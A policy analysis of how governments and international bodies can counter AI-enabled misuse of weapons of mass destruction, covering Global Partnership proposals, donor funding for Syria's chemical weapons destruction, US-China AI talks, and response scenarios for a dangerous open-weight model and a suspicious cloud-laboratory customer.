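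Wilton Park's *The Good, the Bad, and the Actionable* (2025) sets out the workshop's proposals. It is a rapporteur's personal summary, so it does not commit the participants or the Partnership's members to anything. The main ideas were:

- **A shared risk assessment.** One part would set the Partnership's own priorities, and another would help technology companies assess their products.
- **Regular technology reviews.** Members would look for new dangers and useful tools, then test their conclusions in exercises based on possible attacks.
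- **Outreach to small firms.** Chambers of commerce, start-up programmes and investors could help officials find developers who had never thought about weapons.
- **Problem statements for industry.** Members would describe a practical difficulty and invite companies to solve it, as NATO does through its technology accelerator, DIANA.

Outreach to small firms seems most useful for preventing misuse, because the largest AI developers already test their models for weapons risks. The workshop also warned that open "hackathons" suit ordinary cybersecurity better than weapons risks, because inviting a crowd to find dangerous uses could spread knowledge of them. A small firm would therefore need a confidential contact who could help it test a product safely.

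Problem statements need similar care. "Help a customs officer who is not a chemist recognise a controlled chemical" is safe to publish, but a statement that names the chemicals officers at a particular port keep missing would help smugglers.

The report is less reliable on AI institutions. It describes AI safety institutes as designed to compel companies to share information with governments, but the British and American institutes relied mainly on voluntary agreements at the time. Creating an institute would therefore not necessarily give a partner country access to a company's models.

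The workshop's two main examples of existing technology were MATCH and BioTracker. MATCH uses a distributed ledger, a shared record with copies in several places, to track international transfers of dual-use chemicals. If the exporter and the importer must both confirm the same quantity, they can find a discrepancy before either submits its yearly declaration. The technology is not AI, and it cannot detect a false figure that both parties have agreed to report.

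BioTracker, run by the international police organisation INTERPOL, uses machine learning to search large amounts of data for early signs of biological threats. Its value depends on whether police can follow up its warnings, so donors should pay for investigators as well as software.

### What Canada and France did next

By the end of 2025, members of the Global Partnership had launched a strategy and action plan for technologies relevant to WMD, including AI. In its outgoing message, published by the Partnership, Canada also announced a coordination unit to keep work going when the chair changes.

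The Global Partnership's *Innovation for Mitigating Proliferation and Countering Threats of WMD* describes an 18-month pilot that was due to begin in spring 2026. It has three streams: agreeing on a common vocabulary, reviewing technologies and their risks, and running short "sprints" with industry to produce ideas for pilot projects. Even if the sprints go well, a customs office is unlikely to receive a working tool from them before 2028.

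France's priorities for 2026 mostly concerned the Partnership itself. In its welcome statement (Global Partnership, 2026), France promised better governance, outreach to possible new members and more publicity. It mentioned the rapid advance of technology but set no separate objective for AI. According to the ISTC (2026), which carries out such projects, members discussed emerging risks and future funding in Paris in February and planned another session for November.

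France also had to deal with the first independent evaluation of the Partnership, which Chatham House completed in February. According to a Global Partnership summary, the initiative had played a "decisive role" in reducing the risks it was set up to address. Chatham House also found uneven participation, weak continuity between chairs and too much dependence on a few funders and enthusiastic individuals, and it made 17 recommendations. Canada and the United Kingdom, two of the main funders, paid for the study, and Chatham House looked closely at only 13 projects or groups of projects out of thousands. But the criticisms are credible, because Canada's evaluators had heard similar complaints.

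In a joint declaration from their meeting in Paris on 9 and 10 November 2026, the G7 foreign ministers welcomed a donors' conference on repairing the protective structure over the destroyed Chornobyl reactor, a traditional kind of threat-reduction work (G7, 2026). They also warned that malicious actors could use AI for cyberattacks and crime, and stressed security in how governments manage the technology, according to Haberler's *G7 dışişleri bakanları Paris'te yapay zeka yönetişiminde güvenliğin altını çizdi* (2026). Their language on AI could support training for police or nuclear operators, but it is not a promise to pay for any.

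The United States is next in the G7 rotation and should take the chair in January 2027, while the technology pilot is still under way, so its attitude to threat reduction will matter more than usual.

### The American funding halt

The United States has stopped funding work to find and destroy chemical weapons, according to *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 25 October 2026). Koblentz warns that the halt puts critical work at risk, and discusses Syria, where the new government is helping the OPCW deal with what remains of Bashar al-Assad's chemical weapons programme.

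The halt came at a bad time. Syria's UN envoy said that in 2026 the country began destroying chemical weapons materials on its own territory for the first time in more than a decade (L'Orient Today, *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials*, 2026). The United States had been one of seven countries working with Syria on the destruction plan. Its deputy UN ambassador, Tammy Bruce, had told the Security Council that the work was costly and had supported the OPCW's appeal for money and equipment (Arms Control Today, *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination*).

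In an earlier statement to OPCW members, the United States (2025) put the 2026 shortfall in the trust fund for Syria at €6 million and urged others to contribute. A list kept by the Global Partnership shows who was already giving money:

| Donor | Contribution to the OPCW | Purpose | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | €4.45 million | Syria and Ukraine | December 2025 |
| Germany | €2 million | Syria | December 2025 |
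| United Kingdom | £2 million | Syria | July 2025 |
| Netherlands | €500,000 | Syria | December 2025 |
| Italy | €385,000 | Syria | December 2025 |
| Spain | €350,000 | Syria | December 2025 |
| Switzerland | €200,000 | Syria | February 2026 |

Germany, the Netherlands, Italy, Spain and Switzerland together gave just over €3.4 million for Syria in three months. These donors and the EU could probably cover a gap of a few million euros for a year. They would find it harder to replace American specialists and equipment, or to meet the full cost of destruction, which nobody can know until inspectors have found everything.

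New AI projects would often need money from the same donors as existing programmes. A foreign ministry that has to choose should usually fund securing existing weapons before training people to recognise a possible future misuse of AI. AI projects therefore need to be cheap and closely tied to work the partner country already has to do.

### A sample work package

Suppose a middle-income country with a growing chemical industry and several university biology laboratories asks for help. Its export-licensing office has eight staff. The country has basic laws against weapons of mass destruction but has never considered how they apply to AI.

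Canadian spending gives a rough guide to the cost. Over six years, Canada spent C$13 million on 16 projects supporting Resolution 1540. These projects cost about C$0.8 million on average and ranged from C$60,000 to C$3 million. Its 29 chemical security projects cost C$57 million, or about C$2 million on average, and ranged from C$50,000 to C$10.1 million. The following three-year package is hypothetical, and its budgets are estimates within those ranges.

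| Task | Months | Measure of success | Cost (C$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess needs with ministries, police, companies and universities | 1–4 | Ministries agree on a ranked list of gaps and name someone responsible for each | 60,000–150,000 |
| Review criminal law and set up a contact point for warnings from AI companies | 4–18 | A draft law reaches parliament; a test warning reaches the right officer within a day | 150,000–400,000 |
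| Train licensing, customs and police staff, including local trainers | 6–30 | Staff find more planted suspicious cases than before, and still do a year later | 400,000–900,000 |
| Help universities buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders | 9–24 | The share of laboratories following the rule rises, according to purchase records | 150,000–400,000 |
| Adapt existing software for identifying chemicals and checking licence applications | 12–30 | Staff work faster on a test set of applications without missing more suspicious ones | 300,000–1,000,000 |
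| Run a joint exercise and hand over the work | 30–36 | The government funds the staff and software in its next budget | 150,000–350,000 |

The total is between about C$1.2 million and C$3.2 million. The software estimate assumes that the country adapts a tool someone else has built. Canada gave the Stimson Center about C$3 million over six years for chemical security work, including a searchable database that helps people without chemistry training identify controlled chemicals. The center built a prototype first, then planned field tests and a web version for front-line officers. Building a new tool for each country would waste most of that investment.

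The legal review should begin before the police training, because officers need to know which conduct is an offence and what evidence a court will accept. Software should come after the licensing office has put its records into a consistent digital form. The donor should also be able to stop after the first year, because more equipment will not solve the problem if the ministries have not named anyone to run the work by then.

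Testing whether staff can spot suspicious applications would be a better way to judge the training than counting certificates. Instructors could mix eight altered applications, each imitating a front company, into 40 genuine ones. If staff find three of the eight before the course, six immediately afterwards and four a year later, the course helped, but two-thirds of the gain has been lost. A refresher would then probably be worth more than another introductory class. Testing a similar group that has not yet had the course would show whether practice alone explains some of the improvement.

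The package does not include a laboratory for testing advanced AI models. The country does not need one, and it would be expensive and duplicate work elsewhere. The package also leaves out software that designs toxins or plans chemical synthesis, which donors should not supply because customs officers can do their jobs without it. If the country later wants help with AI for its treaty declarations, the proposed OPCW pairing scheme would be a better way to provide it.

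### How these programmes go wrong

One-off training is the most familiar failure. Canada's evaluators found a few projects that gave short courses to people from many countries, with little control over who attended and little follow-up. Some participants in such courses are too senior to use what they learn, and others soon change jobs. If a fifth of an office's trained staff leave each year, only about half remain after three years. Offices could lose people with AI skills even faster, because private companies can pay them more.

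A donor's priorities can also push aside more basic needs. Canada's spending on Resolution 1540 fell every year after 2019–20, to less than C$1 million in each of the last two years under review, as it turned towards issues such as disinformation and emerging technology. It made this shift because it saw growing threats from states, while the resolution concerns non-state actors. But a country without a working export-control law could now find it easier to get money for an AI workshop than for drafting one. The needs assessment should be free to put other needs before AI.

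Donors can reduce this risk by paying for things that are useful whether or not the feared attack happens. Canada supported three laboratories in Ghana that test for infectious animal diseases. When COVID-19 overwhelmed the country's only laboratory testing for that virus, these three laboratories were able to help. Digital licensing records would also be useful even if AI gave smugglers little advantage.

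Equipment and software also fail when nobody pays for upkeep. A chemical database with an old control list may show a newly controlled substance as harmless, which is worse than giving no answer. The donor and the partner government should agree on the yearly cost of updates, repairs and staff before buying anything. The donor could pay the full cost for three years, half in the fourth and nothing after that. If the partner government cannot afford its share, a simpler tool, or a shared one run by a regional organisation, would be better.

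Donors may never be able to show that even a well-run project prevented an attack. Canada's evaluators found strong evidence that its programme had improved skills and equipment, but could not measure how far it had reduced the threat. They also interviewed the intended beneficiaries of only a few projects, so much of their evidence came from organisations that Canada paid. A donor could get better evidence on AI projects by hiring an outside evaluator at the start and having them return two years after the funding ends to repeat the tests and check whether anyone still uses the software.

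## Choosing between an existing initiative and a new one

A government that wants action on AI-enabled misuse has to decide how to use its few specialist diplomats. It can ask existing initiatives to cover AI, push for stronger weapons treaties, or propose a new AI agreement or agency. It can also encourage the United States and China to reach a deal first, or rely on national law and the AI companies. Most governments will combine several of these, but each negotiation leaves fewer diplomats for the others.

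### The case for each option

Existing initiatives have members, contact lists, and usually a mandate broad enough to let them study AI. The Australia Group, for example, extended its controls to DNA synthesis software without a new treaty. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) expect governments to adapt old institutions more often than they build new ones. They note that governments at the first AI Safety Summit, held in Britain in November 2023, looked to "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives" in their declaration. The drawback of using an existing initiative is that its members' old disputes, such as the one over technology transfers in the BWC, carry over into any work on AI.

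UN Secretary-General António Guterres is among those who want stronger treaties, and has criticised the BWC's lack of verification. A better-enforced ban would help against every route to a biological weapon, with or without AI, and would apply to nearly every country. But the treaty's members are unlikely to agree on verification before 2032.

The best-known proposal for a new agency came from OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who in spring 2023 called for an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts". Guterres soon supported the idea. A new agency is appealing because the existing bodies were designed around materials, factories and shipments, and none can require a developer to submit a model for testing before release. A single agency could also hire experts that the BWC's four-person office cannot afford.

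According to Klein and Patrick, interest in a single institution faded within a year because AI raises too many different problems for too many different actors. The comparison with the IAEA also has practical weaknesses. Model weights are much harder to account for than uranium, and the IAEA took a long time to build. President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953, it opened in 1957, and its full-scope safeguards date only from the early 1970s.

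The Trump administration is the most powerful advocate of leaving AI largely to national policy and companies. Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that this would help China catch up, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). A better argument for this option is that AI companies control their own services and can see how customers use them, so they can close an account in minutes. A national court can also compel them to act without a foreign government's permission. The new American policy on synthetic DNA also shows how much one government can require by attaching conditions to its funding.

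National law is weakest when the developer and the victim are in different countries. A strict law in one country does not stop its residents from downloading a model published in another, and a developer may move abroad. National measures can also fail to address weapons of mass destruction. A US executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release, but it is voluntary and mainly concerns cyberattacks.

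### Lewis's objection to a formal agreement

James Lewis (2026) thinks calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons ignore political reality. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, his article published in August by the Center for European Policy Analysis, sets out three conditions for such an agreement. Governments must see the same threat, agree that they need to address it, and keep the number of participants small. The Cuban Missile Crisis met the first condition for nuclear weapons, because it brought American and Soviet leaders who remembered the Second World War close to a worse war. Lewis sees nothing comparable for AI. Russia's views are unclear, and China seems to believe it can manage the risk without pausing development.

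Lewis also expects bad faith. China might join talks mainly to slow the United States down, and in past negotiations on conventional arms it proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. Verification would be difficult too. In 1998, the United States bombed a Sudanese pharmaceutical factory on the strength of satellite images and soil samples. (American officials suspected the factory of involvement in chemical weapons, not biological ones as Lewis writes, but the example still shows the danger of judging a site from a distance.)

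The history of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) shows that states can reach an agreement without a shared sense of threat, but also that some of them may not keep it. Governments concluded the treaty in 1972 without having lived through a biological equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons, largely because it saw little military use for them. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme.

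There is also evidence that the United States and China share some concern. China's official framework for AI safety lists nuclear, biological and chemical misuse among the risks, and in March its diplomats named AI as a proliferation risk in the Security Council. Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, who have taken part in unofficial talks between the two countries for seven years, discuss shared worries about AI-enabled biological risks in Brookings' *From Geneva*, a podcast recorded in 2026. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats". Bessent was describing a goal, however, and none of this evidence shows a willingness to accept limits.

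Lewis is less convincing about the weapons themselves, describing them as easy to make but hard to use and saying that nobody has used one except in a salad bar and a subway car. That overlooks Japan's plague attacks on Chinese cities during the Second World War and the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. "Easy to make" is also doubtful, because most novices in the 2025 laboratory trial could not complete even harmless versions of the basic steps. Fear of infecting their own side restrains armies, but might not restrain a small group that expects to die.

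Lewis seems right on the central question for now, because a formal treaty limiting AI models would need the consent of governments that are competing to build them. But this objection applies much less to modest steps, such as governments warning each other about a dangerous model, and Lewis accepts the need to ask how governments should supplement agreements like the BWC.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

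The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks did not continue under the next American president. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* attributes this to how both sides staffed the talks, with general diplomats and White House officials who had neither technical expertise nor authority over AI models.

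Trump and Xi agreed to restart intergovernmental talks on AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, after a second summit in Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. They could not agree on a name for the dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term, while China's State Council called it an "AI" dialogue.

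Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the United States kept chip export controls out of its proposal for the channel. That was sensible, because a dispute over chips could have blocked an arrangement that helps both sides. But the channel still lacks basic rules. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public account of who would staff it, which incidents would count or what either side should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without common criteria, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

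Before the third summit, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders then agreed on such guardrails, though Trump gave no details. Two months earlier, Trump had been reluctant to add any guardrails because he feared losing the American lead.

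There is a good case for starting with the United States and China. Most of the leading AI developers are in one or the other, and neither government gains if a terrorist group in a third country learns to make a weapon. Asia Society therefore suggests that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks may be the most workable early subject for talks. It considers cyber risks far more sensitive, partly because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure. Former American officials say the talks would also teach Washington about China's advances and weaknesses (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). China's negotiators presumably hope to learn the same about the United States.

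Asia Society sees a more practical obstacle than mistrust, which is that in both the US and China, the people who know how to test advanced models are not the people with power over them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most expertise in government, but companies cooperate with it voluntarily and it cannot stop a release. The White House removed the center's new director after four days in April 2026, and in June officials reportedly told the center to pause publishing evaluations. China has many ministries with an interest in AI but no body with clear authority to evaluate the most advanced models.

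An alert about a weapons risk could therefore reach a government that has nobody ready to check it. The two countries could begin with a short standard notice giving the model's name, where people can get it and a summary of the testers' findings. American secrecy law would make nuclear notices the hardest to share, so it would be better to start with chemical and biological ones. A bilateral channel would still leave out developers in other countries. Asia Society expects one to two years of work to produce limited arrangements rather than a treaty.

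### Overlapping institutions and the UN's new bodies

Klein and Patrick expect AI governance to become a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions, none with authority over the others. Its four functions would be understanding the science, setting standards, sharing the benefits and protecting collective security. Each institution could have members suited to its task, and governments could start with voluntary commitments instead of waiting for a treaty.

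The system against WMD already divides much of its work among separate bodies. If it were extended to AI, the testing institutes could measure uplift, IBBIS could set standards for DNA screening, and the 1540 Committee could ask countries about their criminal laws. This would not require a new headquarters, and a veto in one body would not stop the others.

Klein and Patrick also describe two disadvantages. Without a coordinator, institutions can duplicate each other's work and leave gaps. No institution is currently responsible for dangerous open-weight models, for example. Countries can also choose the forum that suits them or set up a rival one. China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Asia Times. If the United States and its allies wrote rules on biological models by themselves, many countries would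 have another forum to join.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts review existing research and publish a yearly summary, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. The dialogue is a regular meeting where governments and others discuss AI policy. Both deal only with non-military AI, so they could probably consider a terrorist's use of a commercial chatbot but not a state's weapons programme.

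The panel could give every government the same account of the evidence on uplift, which would help countries that have no testers of their own and distrust figures from American companies. It has no power to demand access to a model or to classified results, and a yearly report cannot serve as a warning system. The dialogue could build support for simple practices, such as checking the customers of DNA suppliers, but it cannot oblige anyone to adopt them. It would also let developing countries object before the rules are final.

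The Stimson Center points out that UN members disagree about whether the Security Council should have any role in governing AI. In December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a statement promising to keep following AI's effects on peace and security, but avoided taking a position on governance. Lewis considers the UN the wrong place to begin talks because its membership is so diverse. Lewis is probably right about a first agreement on sensitive tests. The UN is more useful for spreading a practice that a smaller group has already tried.

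### Four trade-offs

**Speed and legitimacy.** The Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 six days after an open debate, and states still complain that fifteen governments legislated for everyone. By contrast, talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention, have lasted more than ten years, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026). States have agreed that the laws of war apply and that humans remain responsible, but in 2025 they were still arguing over whether the definition should include the word "lethal". A rule on AI misuse could avoid both problems if a few governments adopted it quickly and committed to a wider review after two years.

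**Small and universal membership.** The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons work by consensus, so some states have looked for another forum. In May 2025, 96 states attended consultations in New York, where the General Assembly can decide by vote. Supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the UN, as supporters of the bans on landmines and cluster munitions did. But the United States, Russia and China never joined either of those treaties, and an AI treaty without the United States and China would not cover most of the leading developers. A group should at least include the governments whose companies it wants to restrain. The Australia Group is efficient, but it does not include China.

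Whether a rule is legally binding seems to matter less than whether anyone checks compliance and can penalize violations. Resolution 1540 is binding, yet several Southeast Asian states still have no export-control law. The main DNA suppliers' group has voluntary rules, and in one test nearly all the members supplied a fictitious customer. The new American DNA policy is meant to provide both checks and penalties, but it has not yet taken full effect.

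**Secrecy and openness.** The researchers who tested DNA screening on AI-redesigned proteins kept the flaw they found private until the toolmakers had updated their software. That is a good model because the secrecy had a purpose and an end. The secrecy around PSI interdictions has no end date, and outsiders still cannot judge how well the initiative works. The June executive order carries a similar risk because its tests for which models need review are classified, so a developer could struggle to challenge the result. Governments could reduce the risk by letting a few cleared outside experts examine the tests and publish their general conclusions.

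### A dangerous open-weight model

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a new AI model. Three weeks later, a government institute finds strong evidence that the model can seriously help people with basic scientific training develop a biological weapon. By then, thousands of people have downloaded it.

| Time | Who can act | What nobody can do |
|---|---|---|
| Within a day | The developer can take down its copy. Hosting and cloud companies can suspend the model under their own terms. The institute can tell its government, which can warn others. | Recall the copies people have downloaded |
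| Within a month | A second institute can repeat the test. DNA suppliers can tighten their checks. Governments with suitable laws can order hosts to remove the model. | Force removal in a country that refuses, or find everyone who is running the model privately |
| Within a year | Legislatures can require testing before release. The Australia Group can agree on controls for similar models that are still private. | Make the published model or its retrained versions disappear |

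The response on the first day depends almost entirely on companies. If the developer disputes the finding, the hosting companies have to decide whom to believe, and no international body has defined "serious uplift" for them. A government may also lack the legal power to overrule the developer. In June 2026, the United States used export law to make Anthropic block foreign users within days, but Anthropic still held the models' weights, and the same order would achieve little once a company had published them.

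The testers also have to decide whom to tell. A public announcement would alert DNA suppliers and police everywhere, but it would also advertise the model to anyone looking for one like it. It would be better to warn the developer, the main hosts and the suppliers in confidence, then publish a short statement without technical details once the most accessible copies are gone. News of the removal would probably leak within hours, so the warnings need to go out at the same time.

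If the developer were Chinese and the testers American, the new incident channel would be the obvious way to ask for help. Neither government has published anything that shows whether such a finding would count as an incident. The US and Chinese officials who run the channel could settle this in advance by discussing a hypothetical case.

During the first month, stronger checks on DNA orders would probably do more good than searching for remaining copies of the model, because the checks work whichever copy an attacker has. The BWC's proposed science mechanism, by contrast, could take 21 months to report on such a model, and the UN panel might mention it in its next yearly summary. Their advice would come too late for this model but could improve the rules for later ones.

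### A cloud laboratory with a suspicious customer

Suppose an employee of a cloud laboratory notices that three accounts seem to belong to one customer. Each order looks ordinary, but together the orders could be steps towards making a toxic agent. The customer lives abroad, and the employee's manager doesn't want to lose the sales.

| Time | Who can act | What nobody can do |
|---|---|---|
| Within a day | The operator can stop the robots, hold the samples and preserve its records. Police can intervene if the employee reports a likely crime. | See related orders that the customer has placed with other laboratories |
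| Within a month | Police can question the customer through their foreign counterparts. Regulators can ask other laboratories to search their records. The OPCW can advise a government that asks. | Make an uncooperative government investigate a biological case |
| Within a year | The country can license cloud laboratories and require them to check customers. Donors can help others do the same. | Cover laboratories in countries that decline to regulate them |

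The first day looks much better here than for the open-weight model, because the experiment is physical and happens in one building, so the operator can end it with a single decision. The danger is that the operator may choose not to. Few countries require such a company to report suspicious orders, and the police may have no grounds to enter where planning a weapon is not itself a crime. A national duty to report, with protection for employees who do so, would fill this gap without international negotiation.

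International help depends on the kind of weapon. If the host government ignored a chemical case, another member of the CWC could demand a challenge inspection, though states have been reluctant to do so. For a biological case, there would be no inspectors to send, and a permanent member of the Security Council could block an investigation. The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism would not help at this stage either, because the customer has not yet carried out an attack.
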